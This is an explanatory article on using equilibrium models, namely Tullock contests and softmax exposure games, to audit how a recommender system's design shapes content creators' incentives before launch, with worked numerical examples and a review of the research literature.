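# Can Equilibrium Models of Content Creators Audit a Recommender System Before Launch?

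## What the audit is for and the ideas it needs

A recommender system is the software that picks which videos, songs, posts or products each user of an online service sees, and in what order. Creators, meaning anyone who makes content and gains when people see it, watch what the system favours and adjust. Changing the recommender therefore changes what users see right away and what creators make over the following months. Platforms constantly test new algorithms on users before launch, but testing them on creators is much harder.

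In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) proposed to calculate what platforms cannot easily test. Their "pre-deployment audit" treats creators as players in a game who compete for exposure (the number or share of users to whom the system shows a creator's content). The auditor works out where the game would settle under the new algorithm and examines the resulting content before launch. Hron, Krauth and colleagues argue that without such a forecast, platforms learn about bad incentives only once the content has arrived, as with Facebook's 2018 feed change, and fall back on filtering and moderation. Economists had long studied similar games as contests, in which rivals spend effort to win shares of a prize, and much of the mathematics comes from that work.

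### Why a test on users misses creators

In an ordinary A/B test, the platform randomly assigns users to the old or the new algorithm and compares how long each group watches, or how many leave. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so a later difference comes from the algorithm. Hron and colleagues say this method fails for creators because platforms cannot easily split creators into groups and because creators take time to adapt.

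Splitting creators into groups is a problem because they share an audience. Suppose a platform raises the scores of half its creators. Their videos move up in everyone's feed and the other half's videos move down, so comparing the halves counts a transfer of attention as a gain. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, a 2024 paper on creator-side tests, calls this crowding out and finds that it can severely bias the result. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes an extreme case, an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in which the platform raised the relevance scores of some users' posts for two weeks. Raising everyone's scores equally would have left the order of posts unchanged, so the experiment could not show what a general launch would do.

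The solution is to give each group of creators its own group of users, which limits their content to part of the audience. Hron and colleagues considered that a serious obstacle, but platforms have since adopted the design widely. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured its effects at Snap by separating groups without changing the algorithm. For a fixed tenth of viewers, cutting the available creators from 70% to 10% lowered viewing time on new and little-seen posts by 12.3%. Creators whose potential audience shrank from 70% to 10% of viewers received 32.1% less viewing time on such posts and posted 2.4% less. The loss across the whole feed was about a tenth as large, and part of it cancels when both groups are affected equally. The fall in posting, though small, is still a problem for studying creators this way, because the test itself changed how much they posted.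 Platforms can therefore split creators, but they lose some viewing time and take their measurements in a smaller market than the one they will launch into.

The other problem is delay, because creators respond to what they see working, and an algorithm that reaches 2% of users gives them little to see. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports a case from the games platform Roblox. In each of two phases, a redesigned thumbnail format showed no significant effect in tests before launch and a positive effect after launch. Creators may have redrawn their thumbnails to fit the new format, or the recommender's feedback loop may have given more exposure to whatever suited it. The case does not separate the two explanations.

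Zheng and Zhao's definition of the error is more useful here than their example. A platform wants to compare the world after everyone has settled under the new algorithm with the world after everyone has settled under the old one. A small test compares the two algorithms in a world still largely shaped by the old one. The audit tries to predict the settled state directly, but it relies on assumptions where a test would rely on observation.

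### How a recommender ranks, and what exposure is worth

Most recommenders represent each user and each item by an embedding, a list of numbers learned from past behaviour. To score a pair, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products (the inner product). *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) illustrates this with films placed on two scales, horror to romance and comedy to drama. With made-up embeddings of (2, 1) for Alice, a fan of romantic dramas, (2, 2) for *Titanic* and (−2, −2) for *Scary Movie*, *Titanic* scores 2×2 + 1×2 = 6 and *Scary Movie* scores −6, so *Titanic* ranks first for Alice. Classic systems of this kind use 20 to 100 numbers per embedding, and nobody labels the scales in advance. In the standard design today, one neural network produces the user's embedding and another produces the item's. X uses this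 design to find posts from accounts that a user does not follow, according to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*.

A live system usually adds another stage. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ranking at Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users and 10 million creators. Models predict several reactions to each video, such as watch time, likes and shares. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results and shows the videos with the highest totals. A small code edit that changes one weight may have a large effect on a creator whose videos people like but do not finish.

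A creator's share of exposure is the probability that the system shows a user that creator's item instead of a rival's, averaged over all users.

On some platforms, a creator's share of exposure directly determines their share of money. YouTube pools the advertising revenue from its short videos and divides the creators' part by share of views in each country. In YouTube's example, a video with 1 million of a country's 100 million views is allocated £900 of a £90,000 pool, and the creator keeps 45% of that, or £405. On longer videos, YouTube pays creators 55% of net revenue from the ads shown with them. According to YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026), the company paid over $100 billion to creators, artists and media companies in four years.

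Hron and colleagues assume that a creator's gain rises linearly with exposure, which roughly fits the pooled payment. The fit will get worse in February 2027, when YouTube starts sharing the short-video pool only with creators who have at least 10 million qualifying views in 90 days. A creator just below that threshold will then have far more reason to seek an extra view than one who has no hope of reaching it.

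Many creators earn nothing but still respond to attention. Srinivasan (2023) found that people whose Reddit or TikTok posts go viral more than double their output for a month. The size of the response varies widely between users. In the Twitter experiment, one extra like, reply or repost led the average user to spend about 8.4 more seconds on the platform over two weeks, while the most responsive 1% each added more than two minutes. Chen and colleagues point out that creators on Kwai can see likes and comments but not watch time, the figure that matters most for judging whether users are satisfied.

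### Equilibrium, with two creators

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is pure if every player makes one fixed choice, and mixed if at least one player randomises.

Suppose every embedding is a point on a circle, so that a smaller angle between user and item means a better match. Three user groups of equal size, A, B and C, are evenly spaced around the circle. Two creators each place one item, and the system shows every user the nearer item, splitting ties evenly.

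No pure equilibrium exists. Wherever one creator is, the other can choose a spot between two of the groups that is closer to both groups than the first creator is, and so win two-thirds of the users. At a pure equilibrium, each creator would therefore need at least two-thirds of the users, which is impossible because their shares add up to one. Creators limited to one fixed item each would keep moving around the circle in response to each other.

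Now suppose each creator picks A, B or C at random with equal chances and aims exactly at that group. If both pick the same group, they split all the users. If they pick different groups, each wins one and they split the third. Either way, each gets half the users. A creator who instead aims somewhere between A and B wins two groups against a rival at C, but only one against a rival at A or B. That averages to 4/9 of the users, which is less than half. Neither creator gains by deviating, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Hron and colleagues suggest interpreting the random choice as a portfolio, in which a creator divides working time among several kinds of content. They also proved that every game in their family has at least one mixed equilibrium.

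Without group C, the game has pure equilibria. In one, both creators stand midway between A and B, and each gets half the users. A creator who moves towards A wins all of A but loses all of B, and so gains nothing. It is also an equilibrium for one creator to stand at A and the other at B. The users and the algorithm are the same in both cases, but everybody gets a compromise in the first and exactly what they like in the second. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which one will occur, so an audit has to allow for both.

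### The audit in four steps

Hron and colleagues' proposal comes down to the following procedure, and each step rests on something that the auditor has to take for granted.

1. Write down the share rule, the function that turns all creators' choices into each one's exposure. It need not reproduce the platform's code. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) makes the same move by using "algorithm" to mean the allocation that results, whatever computation produces it. The auditor must know the rule, and the rule must hold still. Hron and colleagues fix both the recommender and the population of users, and leave out views that arrive by other routes, such as a link from another website.

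2. State what creators choose and what they want. In Hron and colleagues' game each creator can put an item anywhere in the embedding space, at no cost, and wants only exposure. They concede that such full control is perhaps their least realistic assumption, since a creator can change a title or a topic without knowing how the embedding will move. Other models put the choice elsewhere. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) creators choose quality, pay more for higher quality and earn one unit each time the system recommends them. This step limits everything after it: if creators in the model choose only their topic, the audit cannot warn that they will make less.

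3. Compute the equilibrium. Here the auditor assumes that creators know enough about users and rivals to find their best choice, that they do go after it, and that their adjustments come to rest. Hron and colleagues defend this for YouTube by pointing to the small number of high earners who draw most of the traffic, have detailed analytics and can copy what works. It is a weaker defence for everyone else. When there are several equilibria, the auditor also assumes that the computed one is the one creators would reach.

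4. Compare the content that the equilibrium rewards with the content one wants. Somebody has to decide what that is, and the mathematics offers no help. There is a practical snag as well. The computation returns points in the embedding space, and a list of fifty numbers is not a video that anyone can watch and judge. The auditor has to describe each point indirectly, for instance by which users would rate it highly or which existing creators lie close to it, and trust that the embedding still means the same thing for content that nobody has made yet.

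### Direction, size and winners

An audit can predict which way content will move, how far it will move, and which creators will end up better off. Evidence for one of these predictions is not evidence for the others.

A field experiment at a Kenyan news outlet shows that a model can predict the direction of writers' response without predicting its size. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned writers to be paid per click or per article. Those paid per click got three times as many views per article and moved from local news towards attention-grabbing politics. Almost any model of click-seeking writers would predict the direction of these changes. But these writers also published 74% fewer articles. To predict that number, a model would have to include the choice of how much to write, and someone would have to measure how much more time a more popular article takes to write.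 The writers paid per click earned more per article but less in total, and the outlet's profits rose.

The direction of a predicted effect may be enough for a platform that only wants to know where to look for trouble. Predicting direction takes less information than predicting size, because direction often depends only on which kinds of content gain or lose exposure, while size depends on costs and tastes that have to be estimated from data.

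Predicting which creators will succeed is a separate difficulty. Hron and colleagues give all creators the same skills, so any two can swap places in an equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium. The model can describe the successful positions, say one item aimed at A and another at B, but not who will occupy them. Real creators differ in what they can make and, as the Twitter experiment found, in how strongly they react to attention. To predict winners, an audit therefore needs data on individual creators, which no share rule contains.

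## The Tullock contest: how effort becomes a share of attention

The share rule behind most of these models began as a description of lobbying. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock considered two parties who bid for a political favour, such as a monopoly licence, and who both lose their money, win or lose. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, explain that the higher bidder may still lose because the politician may have other considerations or be unable to tell exactly who bid more. Economists call this kind of spending rent-seeking because it goes into capturing an existing gain instead of creating a new one.

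Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, trace the general idea behind the formula to Luce's 1959 theory of how individuals choose, and cite a 1958 advertising game by Friedman as an early use of the same ratio. Advertisers compete to be noticed, so the idea extends naturally to attention. Falkinger (2003), in *Attention Economies*, made that extension by asking which firms, news agencies and parties attract enough attention to survive when people cannot take in everything. In Falkinger's model, technology that extends every sender's reach can reduce the total number of surviving senders, even while each person hears from more of them, because separate local audiences merge into one.

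*Competing for Attention in Social Communication Markets* (Iyer and Katona, 2016) applies the contest to social media. A follower's chance of listening to a sender depends on how often that sender posts compared with everyone else who reaches the follower. When all senders can reach more people, they compete more for the same followers. Each sender posts more but gains less, so fewer people post at all. Iyer and Katona offer this as an explanation for industry figures in which 10% of Twitter users write 90% of the tweets. In thinly connected networks the effect reverses, because an extra link mostly adds a new listener and little competition.

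### Equal creators

In a Tullock contest with n players, player i puts in effort xᵢ and receives this share of the prize:

xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)

If nobody makes an effort, everyone gets an equal share. For creators, effort could mean hours, money or the number of videos posted, and the prize V is the value of all the exposure. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. At r = 0, effort makes no difference. A creator who puts in 10% more effort than their only rival gets 52% of the exposure at r = 1, 72% at r = 10 and practically all of it at r = 100.

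Starting with r = 1 makes sense because it matches a simple lottery. Suppose only one of 100 videos becomes a hit, and each has the same chance. A creator who made 20 of them has a 20% chance of owning the hit, which is the Tullock share at r = 1. Jia and colleagues describe the same equivalence for research tournaments, in which firms run many trials and the best idea wins.

To find the equilibrium, let each unit of effort cost 1, so that a creator wants to maximise V times the share, minus xᵢ. Write S for the sum in the denominator. One more unit of effort raises the share at the rate r·xᵢ^(r−1)·(S − xᵢ^r)/S², and the creator should stop when V times that rate has fallen to 1, the cost of the unit. If all n creators choose the same effort x, then S = n·x^r and the condition reduces to r(n−1)V/(n²x) = 1. Each creator's effort is therefore

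x = r(n−1)V/n²

At r = 1, each creator's effort is worth a quarter of the prize when there are two creators and 9% of it when there are ten. Individual effort falls as more creators compete, but total effort, r(n−1)V/n, rises from half the prize to 90%.

Each creator keeps V/n minus this effort, or V[n − r(n−1)]/n². If r exceeds n/(n−1), this payoff is negative and a creator would do better by making no effort, so the formula no longer gives an equilibrium. The limit is r = 2 for two creators, 1.11 for ten and close to 1 for a large crowd. Corchón derives the same effort and payoff in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field.

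Beyond the limit, identical creators can make different levels of effort in equilibrium. With three creators the limit is 1.5, but a pure equilibrium still exists at r = 1.6. Two creators each put in effort worth 0.4V, and the third stays out because any effort it made would exceed the value of the attention it gained. Above r = 2, identical creators have no pure equilibrium.

The assumption of constant unit costs is easy to relax. Suppose the cost of effort is x^ρ, where ρ is the cost exponent, so at ρ = 2 doubling effort quadruples its cost. If we measure effort by its cost, y = x^ρ, the share rule becomes a Tullock rule in y with exponent r/ρ. All the results above then hold for spending, with r/ρ in place of r. Steep costs thus offset high decisiveness, and an auditor who sees only creators' spending and exposure cannot tell a highly decisive contest with steep costs from a less decisive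 one with flatter costs if r/ρ is the same in both.

Whether high effort is bad depends on what it produces. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing useful from those that do, since a planner would want to stop many of the first kind and might subsidise the second. A lobbyist's spending is a waste to society. A creator's effort may go into a better video or into the tenth version of a thumbnail, and the Tullock formula represents both as x.

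### Unequal costs

Some creators need less time or money than others to get the same result. Let creator i pay cᵢ per unit of effort, set r = 1, and write X for total effort. Creator i's best choice now satisfies V(X − xᵢ)/X² = cᵢ. Adding up these conditions over all n creators gives V(n−1)/X = Σc, where Σc is the sum of the unit costs, and so

X = V(n−1)/Σc

Putting this back into creator i's own condition gives the share:

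xᵢ/X = 1 − (n−1)cᵢ/Σc

Suppose three creators have unit costs of 1, 1 and 1.5. The costs sum to 3.5, so the first two each get 1 − 2/3.5, or 43%, of the attention, and the third gets 1 − 3/3.5, or 14%. Each creator's net gain is V times the square of their share. The third creator, whose costs are 50% higher, therefore gets a third of the exposure and a ninth of the net gain that each of the others gets.

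| Third creator's unit cost | Share of each of the other two | Third creator's share | Third creator's net gain (% of prize) | Total spending (% of prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 11% | 67% |
| 1.25 | 38% | 23% | 5% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 14% | 2% | 61% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The third creator quits when its cost per unit of effort reaches 2. When the other two compete alone, X is V/2, so a first small unit of effort from the third would earn V/X, or 2. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Doubling V doubles everyone's effort and leaves the shares unchanged, so in this model a platform cannot bring weak creators back by attracting a bigger audience.

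With m active creators, each must have a unit cost below m/(m−1) times the group's average. With three creators, the limit is 50% above the average, but with a hundred it is about 1%. Taken literally, the model implies that a large platform would keep only creators with almost identical costs. Real platforms have millions of amateurs, partly because creators do not all compete for the same users and partly because many amateurs enjoy making things.

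The recommender can also create inequality. Corchón analyzes a contest among three players with equal costs whose efforts are weighted 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Equal efforts would give the third player 25%, but in equilibrium it gets 14% because it makes only half as much effort as each of the others. Equal weights with costs of 1, 1 and 1.5 produce the same shares, so data on exposure alone cannot show whether a creator is inefficient or the algorithm puts it at a disadvantage. Unequal weights are amplified in this way only when there are at least three players. When two players with equal costs compete under unequal weights, both make the same effort and their shares equal the weights.

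Higher decisiveness turns a given difference in costs into a larger difference in exposure. If two creators have unit costs of 1 and 1.5, they spend the same amount in equilibrium and their shares are in the ratio 1.5^r. The split is 55 to 45 at r = 0.5, 60 to 40 at r = 1 and 65 to 35 at r = 1.5. Total spending rises from 25% of the prize to 48% and then 68%, and at r = 1.5 the weaker creator keeps only about 1% of the prize after costs. Even the stronger creator may be worse off than if exposure were split equally at no cost. At r = 1, it is better off competing only if its rival's unit cost is more than about 2.4 times its own.

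Creators who compete on several topics at once are harder to model. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two players with different costs who compete in n Tullock contests simultaneously, for prizes that depend on how many each wins. To guarantee a single, pure equilibrium for every such prize rule and every gap in costs, r must be at most 1/⌈n/2⌉, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. With ten contests, the limit is 0.2, and it falls to 0.1 if the prizes may also depend on which player wins. Pure equilibria can exist above these limits, but an auditor could no longer count on finding one, or only one.

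### When the best takes everything

As r grows without limit, the Tullock contest turns into an all-pay auction, in which the player with the highest effort wins the whole prize and no player recovers the effort they put in. A recommender that shows all users only the highest-scoring video would create something close to this, since the losing creators have already put effort into making their videos.

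There is no pure equilibrium here. If one of two creators spends a fixed effort below V, the other can spend slightly more and win the whole prize. If one spends V, the other's best reply is to stay out, but then the first could have won with almost no effort. In the mixed equilibrium, each creator picks an effort at random between 0 and V, with every level equally likely. An effort of x then wins with probability x/V, for an expected prize of x, so every choice breaks even on average. Each creator spends V/2 on average, so together they spend an average of V, the full value of the prize.

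Tullock's own calculations seemed to show that players could spend more than the prize was worth. At r = 3, the effort formula for two players gives 0.75V each, or 150% of the prize in total, and economists debated for years how rational people could waste so much. But the formula fails above r = 2, because each player would rather bid nothing. Baye and colleagues showed that in the true mixed equilibrium, expected total spending never exceeds the prize. This limit is also closer than the formula's 150% to the result of a laboratory test at r = 3, in which players spent 84% of the prize. The limit applies only to average spending, and in the two-player auction, total spending exceeds V half the time.

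A mixed equilibrium of this kind is a weak forecast for an audit. It gives the average effort over many rounds, but in any one round a creator might do almost nothing or put in effort worth nearly as much as the prize. Rank-based rules have the same problem. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* proves that no pure equilibrium exists if any two ranks receive different exposure.

### Would a personalised feed obey the rule?

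So far the share rule has been an assumption. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived it from properties that a contest might reasonably have. Five properties together imply that the share is f(xᵢ) divided by the sum of everyone's f(x), for some increasing function f. A sixth, about scale, makes f(x) equal to x^r, which gives the Tullock rule. The table compares each property with how a personalised recommender behaves.

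| Property | What it requires | In a personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect discrimination | Any effort above zero earns some exposure | Fails if users see only the top-scoring items |
| Monotonicity | More effort raises one's own share and lowers the others' | Doubtful, as a longer video takes more work and may lose viewers |
| Anonymity | If two creators swap efforts, they swap shares | Fails for any user who prefers one of them |
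| Independence | Creators outside the contest do not affect it | Can fail, as their old content helped train the embeddings |
| Consistency | Removing one creator leaves the others' shares in the same proportion | Fails when users differ in taste |
| Scale | Doubling all efforts leaves shares unchanged | Plausible for a count of videos, unclear for quality |

The scale property is the easiest to replace. If we instead require that the shares stay the same when every effort increases by the same amount, f becomes an exponential, which gives the softmax rule that Hron and colleagues use in their exposure games.

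Jia and colleagues describe a weighted version of the rule that drops anonymity by multiplying each player's effort by that player's fixed advantage. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives each user-creator pair its own weight, based on how relevant the creator is to that user. Its model reduces to the classic Tullock contest when there is a single user who finds all creators equally relevant.

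Skaperdas's proof relies more on independence and consistency, which together are harder to defend. They imply that the relative shares of any two players depend only on those two players' efforts. Suppose half of all users are cooking fans and half are comedy fans, and a creator's effort counts nine times as much with fans of its subject as with other users. One cooking creator and one comedy creator who make equal efforts each get 50% of exposure. If a second cooking creator joins and makes the same effort, the Tullock rule would give each of the three a third, but here the two cooking creators get 28% each and the comedy creator gets 44%. Each user still divides attention by a weighted Tullock rule that satisfies independence. Independence fails only when users with different tastes are added together.

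An auditor who applied the plain rule to the whole platform would therefore underestimate how much a newcomer hurts similar creators and overestimate the harm to all others. The error would be small for a trending chart that is the same for all users and large for a feed built around personal taste.

Consistency can fail for reasons other than differences in taste. Corchón calls it debatable even for ordinary contests, and gives a sports league as a counterexample. Three teams play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 wins one match against team 2 and draws the other, and team 2 wins both its matches against team 3. Team 1 either wins both matches against team 3 or loses both, with equal chances. Team 1 and team 2 then each win the league half the time, but if team 3 withdraws, team 1 always wins. A feed that never shows two cooking videos in a row could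 likewise break consistency for a single user, because one creator's place would depend on which others were available.

### User-generated content as a contest

Arpita Ghosh and Preston McAfee applied the contest to websites in 2011, with a model of review sites, question forums and video platforms. In *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, Ghosh explains that the model differs from earlier contest theory because people choose whether to contribute as well as how good to make their contribution, and they do it for exposure. Most contest models fix the number of players in advance, but many websites fail because too few people take part.

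In Corchón's version of the Tullock contest with free entry, fewer creators enter as r rises and exposure depends more on quality, but each makes more effort. Suppose total exposure is worth 100 and each creator gives up 1 by taking part. Creators enter until the last one only just gains. At r = 0, when quality has no effect on exposure, 100 creators enter and none makes any effort beyond taking part. At r = 0.5, about 51 enter and each puts in effort worth roughly 1. At r = 1, only 10 enter, but each puts in effort worth 9. Ghosh and McAfee's model also predicts a large amount of poor content when exposure doesn't depend on quality, and Ghosh notes that this happens in practice.

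A larger audience eases the conflict. If total exposure is worth 10,000 instead of 100, the contest at r = 1 attracts 100 creators who each spend 99, so both participation and effort rise. The bigger prize draws creators in because taking part now has a fixed cost, which a larger audience can cover. A bigger prize still would not bring back a creator whose cost per unit of effort is too high.

Ghosh and McAfee looked for a rule for achieving both high quality and high participation on sites with very large audiences. Their rule shows each contribution to a set number of viewers, A, and removes it unless all of them rate it positively. If an item's quality q is the chance that any one viewer likes it, and ratings are independent, the item survives with probability q^A. When many items survive and share the audience equally, A therefore works much like decisiveness in a Tullock contest. With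 ten test viewers, an item that 95% of people like survives 60% of the time, and one that 90% like survives 35% of the time. As the audience grows, a suitable choice of A brings quality close to the best possible while the number of contributors keeps rising. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) classes this rule as a barrier to entry, which economists often blame for monopoly but which can also protect consumers.

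Ghosh also reports that a site that ranks items by votes gets better content than one that divides attention in proportion to positive votes, at least when the audience is very large. The proportional rule resembles a Tullock contest with r = 1, so the most familiar version of the model may not be the best one for a platform.

Attention also differs from a cash prize in how a platform can divide it. Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, observe that the people who look at the second item on a page are mostly a subset of those who looked at the first. A site can hide the second item, but it cannot transfer that item's viewers to the first, because they have already seen the first. A Tullock contest, however, always divides the same fixed total. Jia and colleagues list a variant for contests that may end without a winner, which adds a constant to the denominator.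 The constant could represent users who look at nothing and close the app.

The largest simplification in this early work, which Ghosh acknowledges, is that quality is a single number, the same for every user. Under that assumption, a site only has to find the good content and show it to everyone. Hron and colleagues' game includes differences in taste, but content takes no effort to produce, so the game can't explain effort as Tullock's model was built to do.

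## Exposure games: a recommender in place of the fixed share rule

A personalised Tullock contest needs a weight for each creator with each user. In an exposure game, the creators choose these weights. Hron and colleagues let each creator place an item in the recommender's embedding space, and the recommender's scoring formula turns the positions into exposure.

### The definition

Each user is a point c in a space of d dimensions, and a distribution gives the amount of traffic from each point. Each of n creators chooses an item embedding s of length 1. User c then sees creator i's item with probability

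pᵢ(c) = exp(c·sᵢ/τ) / [exp(c·s₁/τ) + … + exp(c·sₙ/τ)]

where c·s is the inner product, or score, and τ is the temperature. The creator's payoff is this probability averaged over all users. The formula is the softmax. At τ = 0 it becomes a "hardmax", which gives the user to the top-scoring item, and as τ grows every creator's share approaches 1/n. The length limit stops creators from raising their scores for ever by stretching their embeddings, which Hron and colleagues say does not happen in practice.

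The temperature τ combines deliberate exploration, the attention users give to lower-ranked items, and some of the randomness in users' behaviour. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) treats the exposure game as a special case of a wider model in which the same parameter represents noise in users' decisions. An auditor needs to know how much of τ the platform controls, because the platform can reduce exploration but not the randomness in its users' decisions.

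The effect of τ also depends on the length of the user embeddings. Doubling the length of every user embedding has the same effect as halving τ, so an auditor can't assume that a temperature that is high for one system is also high for another.

### The Tullock contest inside it

Take a single user and define creator i's effort as xᵢ = exp(c·sᵢ). Then exp(c·sᵢ/τ) is xᵢ^(1/τ), and the creator's share is

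xᵢ^(1/τ) / (x₁^(1/τ) + … + xₙ^(1/τ))

This is the Tullock rule with decisiveness r = 1/τ. A temperature of 1 corresponds to the simple lottery, and a temperature of 0.05 to r = 20. Jia and colleagues call the two forms isomorphic up to a logarithm. They also describe how the softmax can arise from a judge who makes random errors. If the judge adds an independent error from an extreme value distribution to each score and picks the highest total, the chances of winning are exactly the softmax shares.

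The identity holds for shares but not for costs. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares Tullock's rule, which depends on the ratio of efforts, with the softmax, which depends on their difference. A player who makes no effort still gets a share under the softmax, but under Tullock's rule loses everything to anyone who makes some. In Hirshleifer's model, a player's cost is proportional to the score itself, and if the softmax is flat enough for the size of the prize, neither of two equal players makes any effort. That can't happen under Tullock's rule, because either player could then take the whole prize with a tiny effort. An auditor who adds costs to an exposure game therefore has to decide whether a creator's cost is proportional to the score or to its exponential.

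The original game has no costs, because creators choose a direction instead of an amount of effort. It has a separate contest for every user, and a creator enters all of them with the same item. Turning that item towards one user usually turns it away from another, whereas more effort in the plain Tullock contest increases a creator's whole share.

### Two creators and two groups of users

Suppose 70% of users are at (1, 0) and 30% are at (0, 1). The average user is at (0.7, 0.3), and the item of length 1 that points the same way is at (0.919, 0.394). If both creators choose it, each gets half the exposure. The table shows what happens if one creator moves to (1, 0), which suits the larger group perfectly and the smaller group not at all.

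| Temperature τ | Mover's share of larger group | Mover's share of smaller group | Mover's total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 40.3% | 0.485 |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 12.2% | 0.457 |
| 0.1 | 69.2% | 1.9% | 0.490 |
| 0.05 | 83.4% | 0.04% | 0.584 |

At τ = 1, the move does not benefit the mover, because its score with the larger group rises by only 0.081 while its score with the smaller group falls by 0.394. At τ = 0.05, even the small lead wins most of the larger group, which outweighs the loss of the smaller one. The move becomes beneficial when τ drops below about 0.09.

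The rival can then respond to a creator at (1, 0) with an item tilted seven degrees towards the smaller group. This item wins 92% of that group and still 46% of the larger one, for a total of 0.600. So (1, 0) is not stable either, and this game has no pure equilibrium at τ = 0.05.

An equilibrium reappears at τ = 0. If both creators are at (1, 0) and the best match receives all the exposure, a creator who tilts even slightly loses the entire larger group, so neither moves. At any positive temperature, there is no longer an equilibrium here, because a slight enough tilt loses almost none of the larger group's exposure. As τ approaches zero, the gain from the best tilt approaches 0.15 of all exposure. In an audit, a winner-takes-all model is therefore a poor stand-in for a recommender that explores only a little.

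At τ = 0.05, a creator who turns two degrees from the average direction towards (1, 0) loses a little exposure, but one who turns five degrees gains exposure. In this example, the average direction is a local optimum at every positive temperature. A creator or computer search that makes only small adjustments would therefore stay there and never find the better position.

### What the theorems establish

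A mixed equilibrium always exists. For τ above zero, this follows from a standard 1952 theorem, because exposure changes smoothly as items move and the set of possible items is closed and bounded. A pure equilibrium need not exist. Hron and colleagues prove this for the softmax using the same two directions as the example above, with weights of two-thirds and one-third.

They also proved that when there are two creators and no embedding has a negative entry, the average direction is the only possible pure equilibrium under the softmax. When a creator adjusts an item slightly, the effect on each user is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the creator's current share of that user. Evenly split users therefore get the most weight, and users whom one creator has nearly won get little. With two creators, one has p and the other has 1 − p, so both weigh the users identically and want to point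 in the same direction. They then split every user equally, so all users get the same weight and the shared direction is that of the average user.

The argument fails with more creators. With four creators and two equal groups of users at (1, 0) and (0, 1), all four creators can settle halfway between the groups when τ = 1. At τ = 0.25 they can't, because one who moved to (1, 0) would raise its exposure from 0.25 to about 0.27. Instead, two creators can settle near each group, each about 2.4 degrees away from it in the direction of the rivals on the other side. Hron and colleagues call this "protective positioning", where creators guard a niche by moving towards the users they are most likely to lose.

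The theorem for high temperatures concerns approximate equilibria, in which no creator can gain more than some small amount ε by moving. If the average user embedding is not zero, then for any ε there is a temperature above which all creators choosing the direction of that average is such an equilibrium. Any move that would still benefit a creator stays close to the average direction, and gets closer as the temperature τ rises. The temperature needed for this crowding is lower when users mostly point the same way, and higher when their tastes nearly cancel out or when there are many creators.

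Depending on τ, the same users can produce zero, one, several or infinitely many approximate pure equilibria. Having infinitely many gives little basis for predicting content. In the two-group example at τ = 100, no creator can gain more than 0.005 of exposure by moving from any position, so every arrangement is an equilibrium to within that tolerance.

### Why exploration can make content more uniform

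One would expect a recommender that shows more unusual items to encourage people to make them. The exposure game gives the opposite answer, and a simple approximation explains why. When τ is large, the softmax is nearly a straight line:

pᵢ(c) ≈ 1/n + (c·sᵢ − average score of all items for c) / (nτ)

An extra point of score then adds the same exposure with every user, whether or not that user was already close to choosing the item. Total exposure therefore depends on users only through their average, and the creator does best by pointing the item at that average. Making a niche item is worthwhile only when a small lead in score with some group wins a much larger share of that group, which requires a steep share rule. Exploration flattens the rule, which gives niche items some exposure to everyone but takes away much of the audience that would have justified making them.

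The four-creator example separates the immediate effect from the later one. With creators in their niches at τ = 0.25, the average match between a user and the item shown is 0.98. If the platform raises τ to 1 and nobody reacts, the match falls to 0.73, because users see more of the wrong items. Once all four creators have moved to the middle, it is 0.71 and only one kind of content is left. A test on users would find the first fall and miss the second. (The model leaves out what the platform learns from exploring, which is usually the reason for doing it.)

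The prediction depends on very small incentives, though, and they are weakest at the temperatures where the model's content is most uniform. In the two-group example, a creator that moves from the average direction to (1, 0) loses 3% of its exposure at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 10. Someone who prefers making one kind of video, or is better at it, would probably ignore such a loss.

*The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) does include a reason for creators to stay put. Each creator starts with an original document and incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from it, and all compete over a single query. When the best match gets all the exposure and the penalty is large, there may be no pure equilibrium. Two creators who start in the same place outdo each other until one gives up, and the winner then moves back towards its original, much as in the all-pay auction.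 Under the softmax, cycles remain possible, but simulated creators who took turns making improvements almost always settled down. The paper also presents a rule that guarantees they settle, in which exposure rises linearly with a creator's relevance relative to the average of its rivals.

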